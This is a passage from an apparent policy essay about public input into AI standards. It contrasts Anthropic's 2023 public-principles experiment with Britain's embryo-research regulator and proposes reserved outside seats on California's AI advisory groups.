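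In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the resulting principles. The model performed about as well as one trained on the company's own principles and showed less social bias in tests. So ordinary people can contribute to a standard without making the product much worse. But Anthropic decided what to ask and what to do with the answers, and no one outside the United States took part.

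Britain's rules on embryo research give the public more power. In 1990 Parliament banned laboratories from keeping a human embryo alive for more than 14 days. A regulator licenses and inspects the laboratories. The law bars doctors and embryo researchers from chairing it or holding most of its other seats. Scientists explain what is possible and check the work, but they can't change the limit.

AI could follow the same pattern. A legislature would set limits on the gravest risks, assessors would test whether a model stayed within them, and people from outside the industry would help decide which harms to test for. California's agency could begin by giving patients, teachers and workers reserved seats in the groups that will advise it on standards. That would still leave out most of the people a frontier model can affect, because they live in other countries and have no vote in California.
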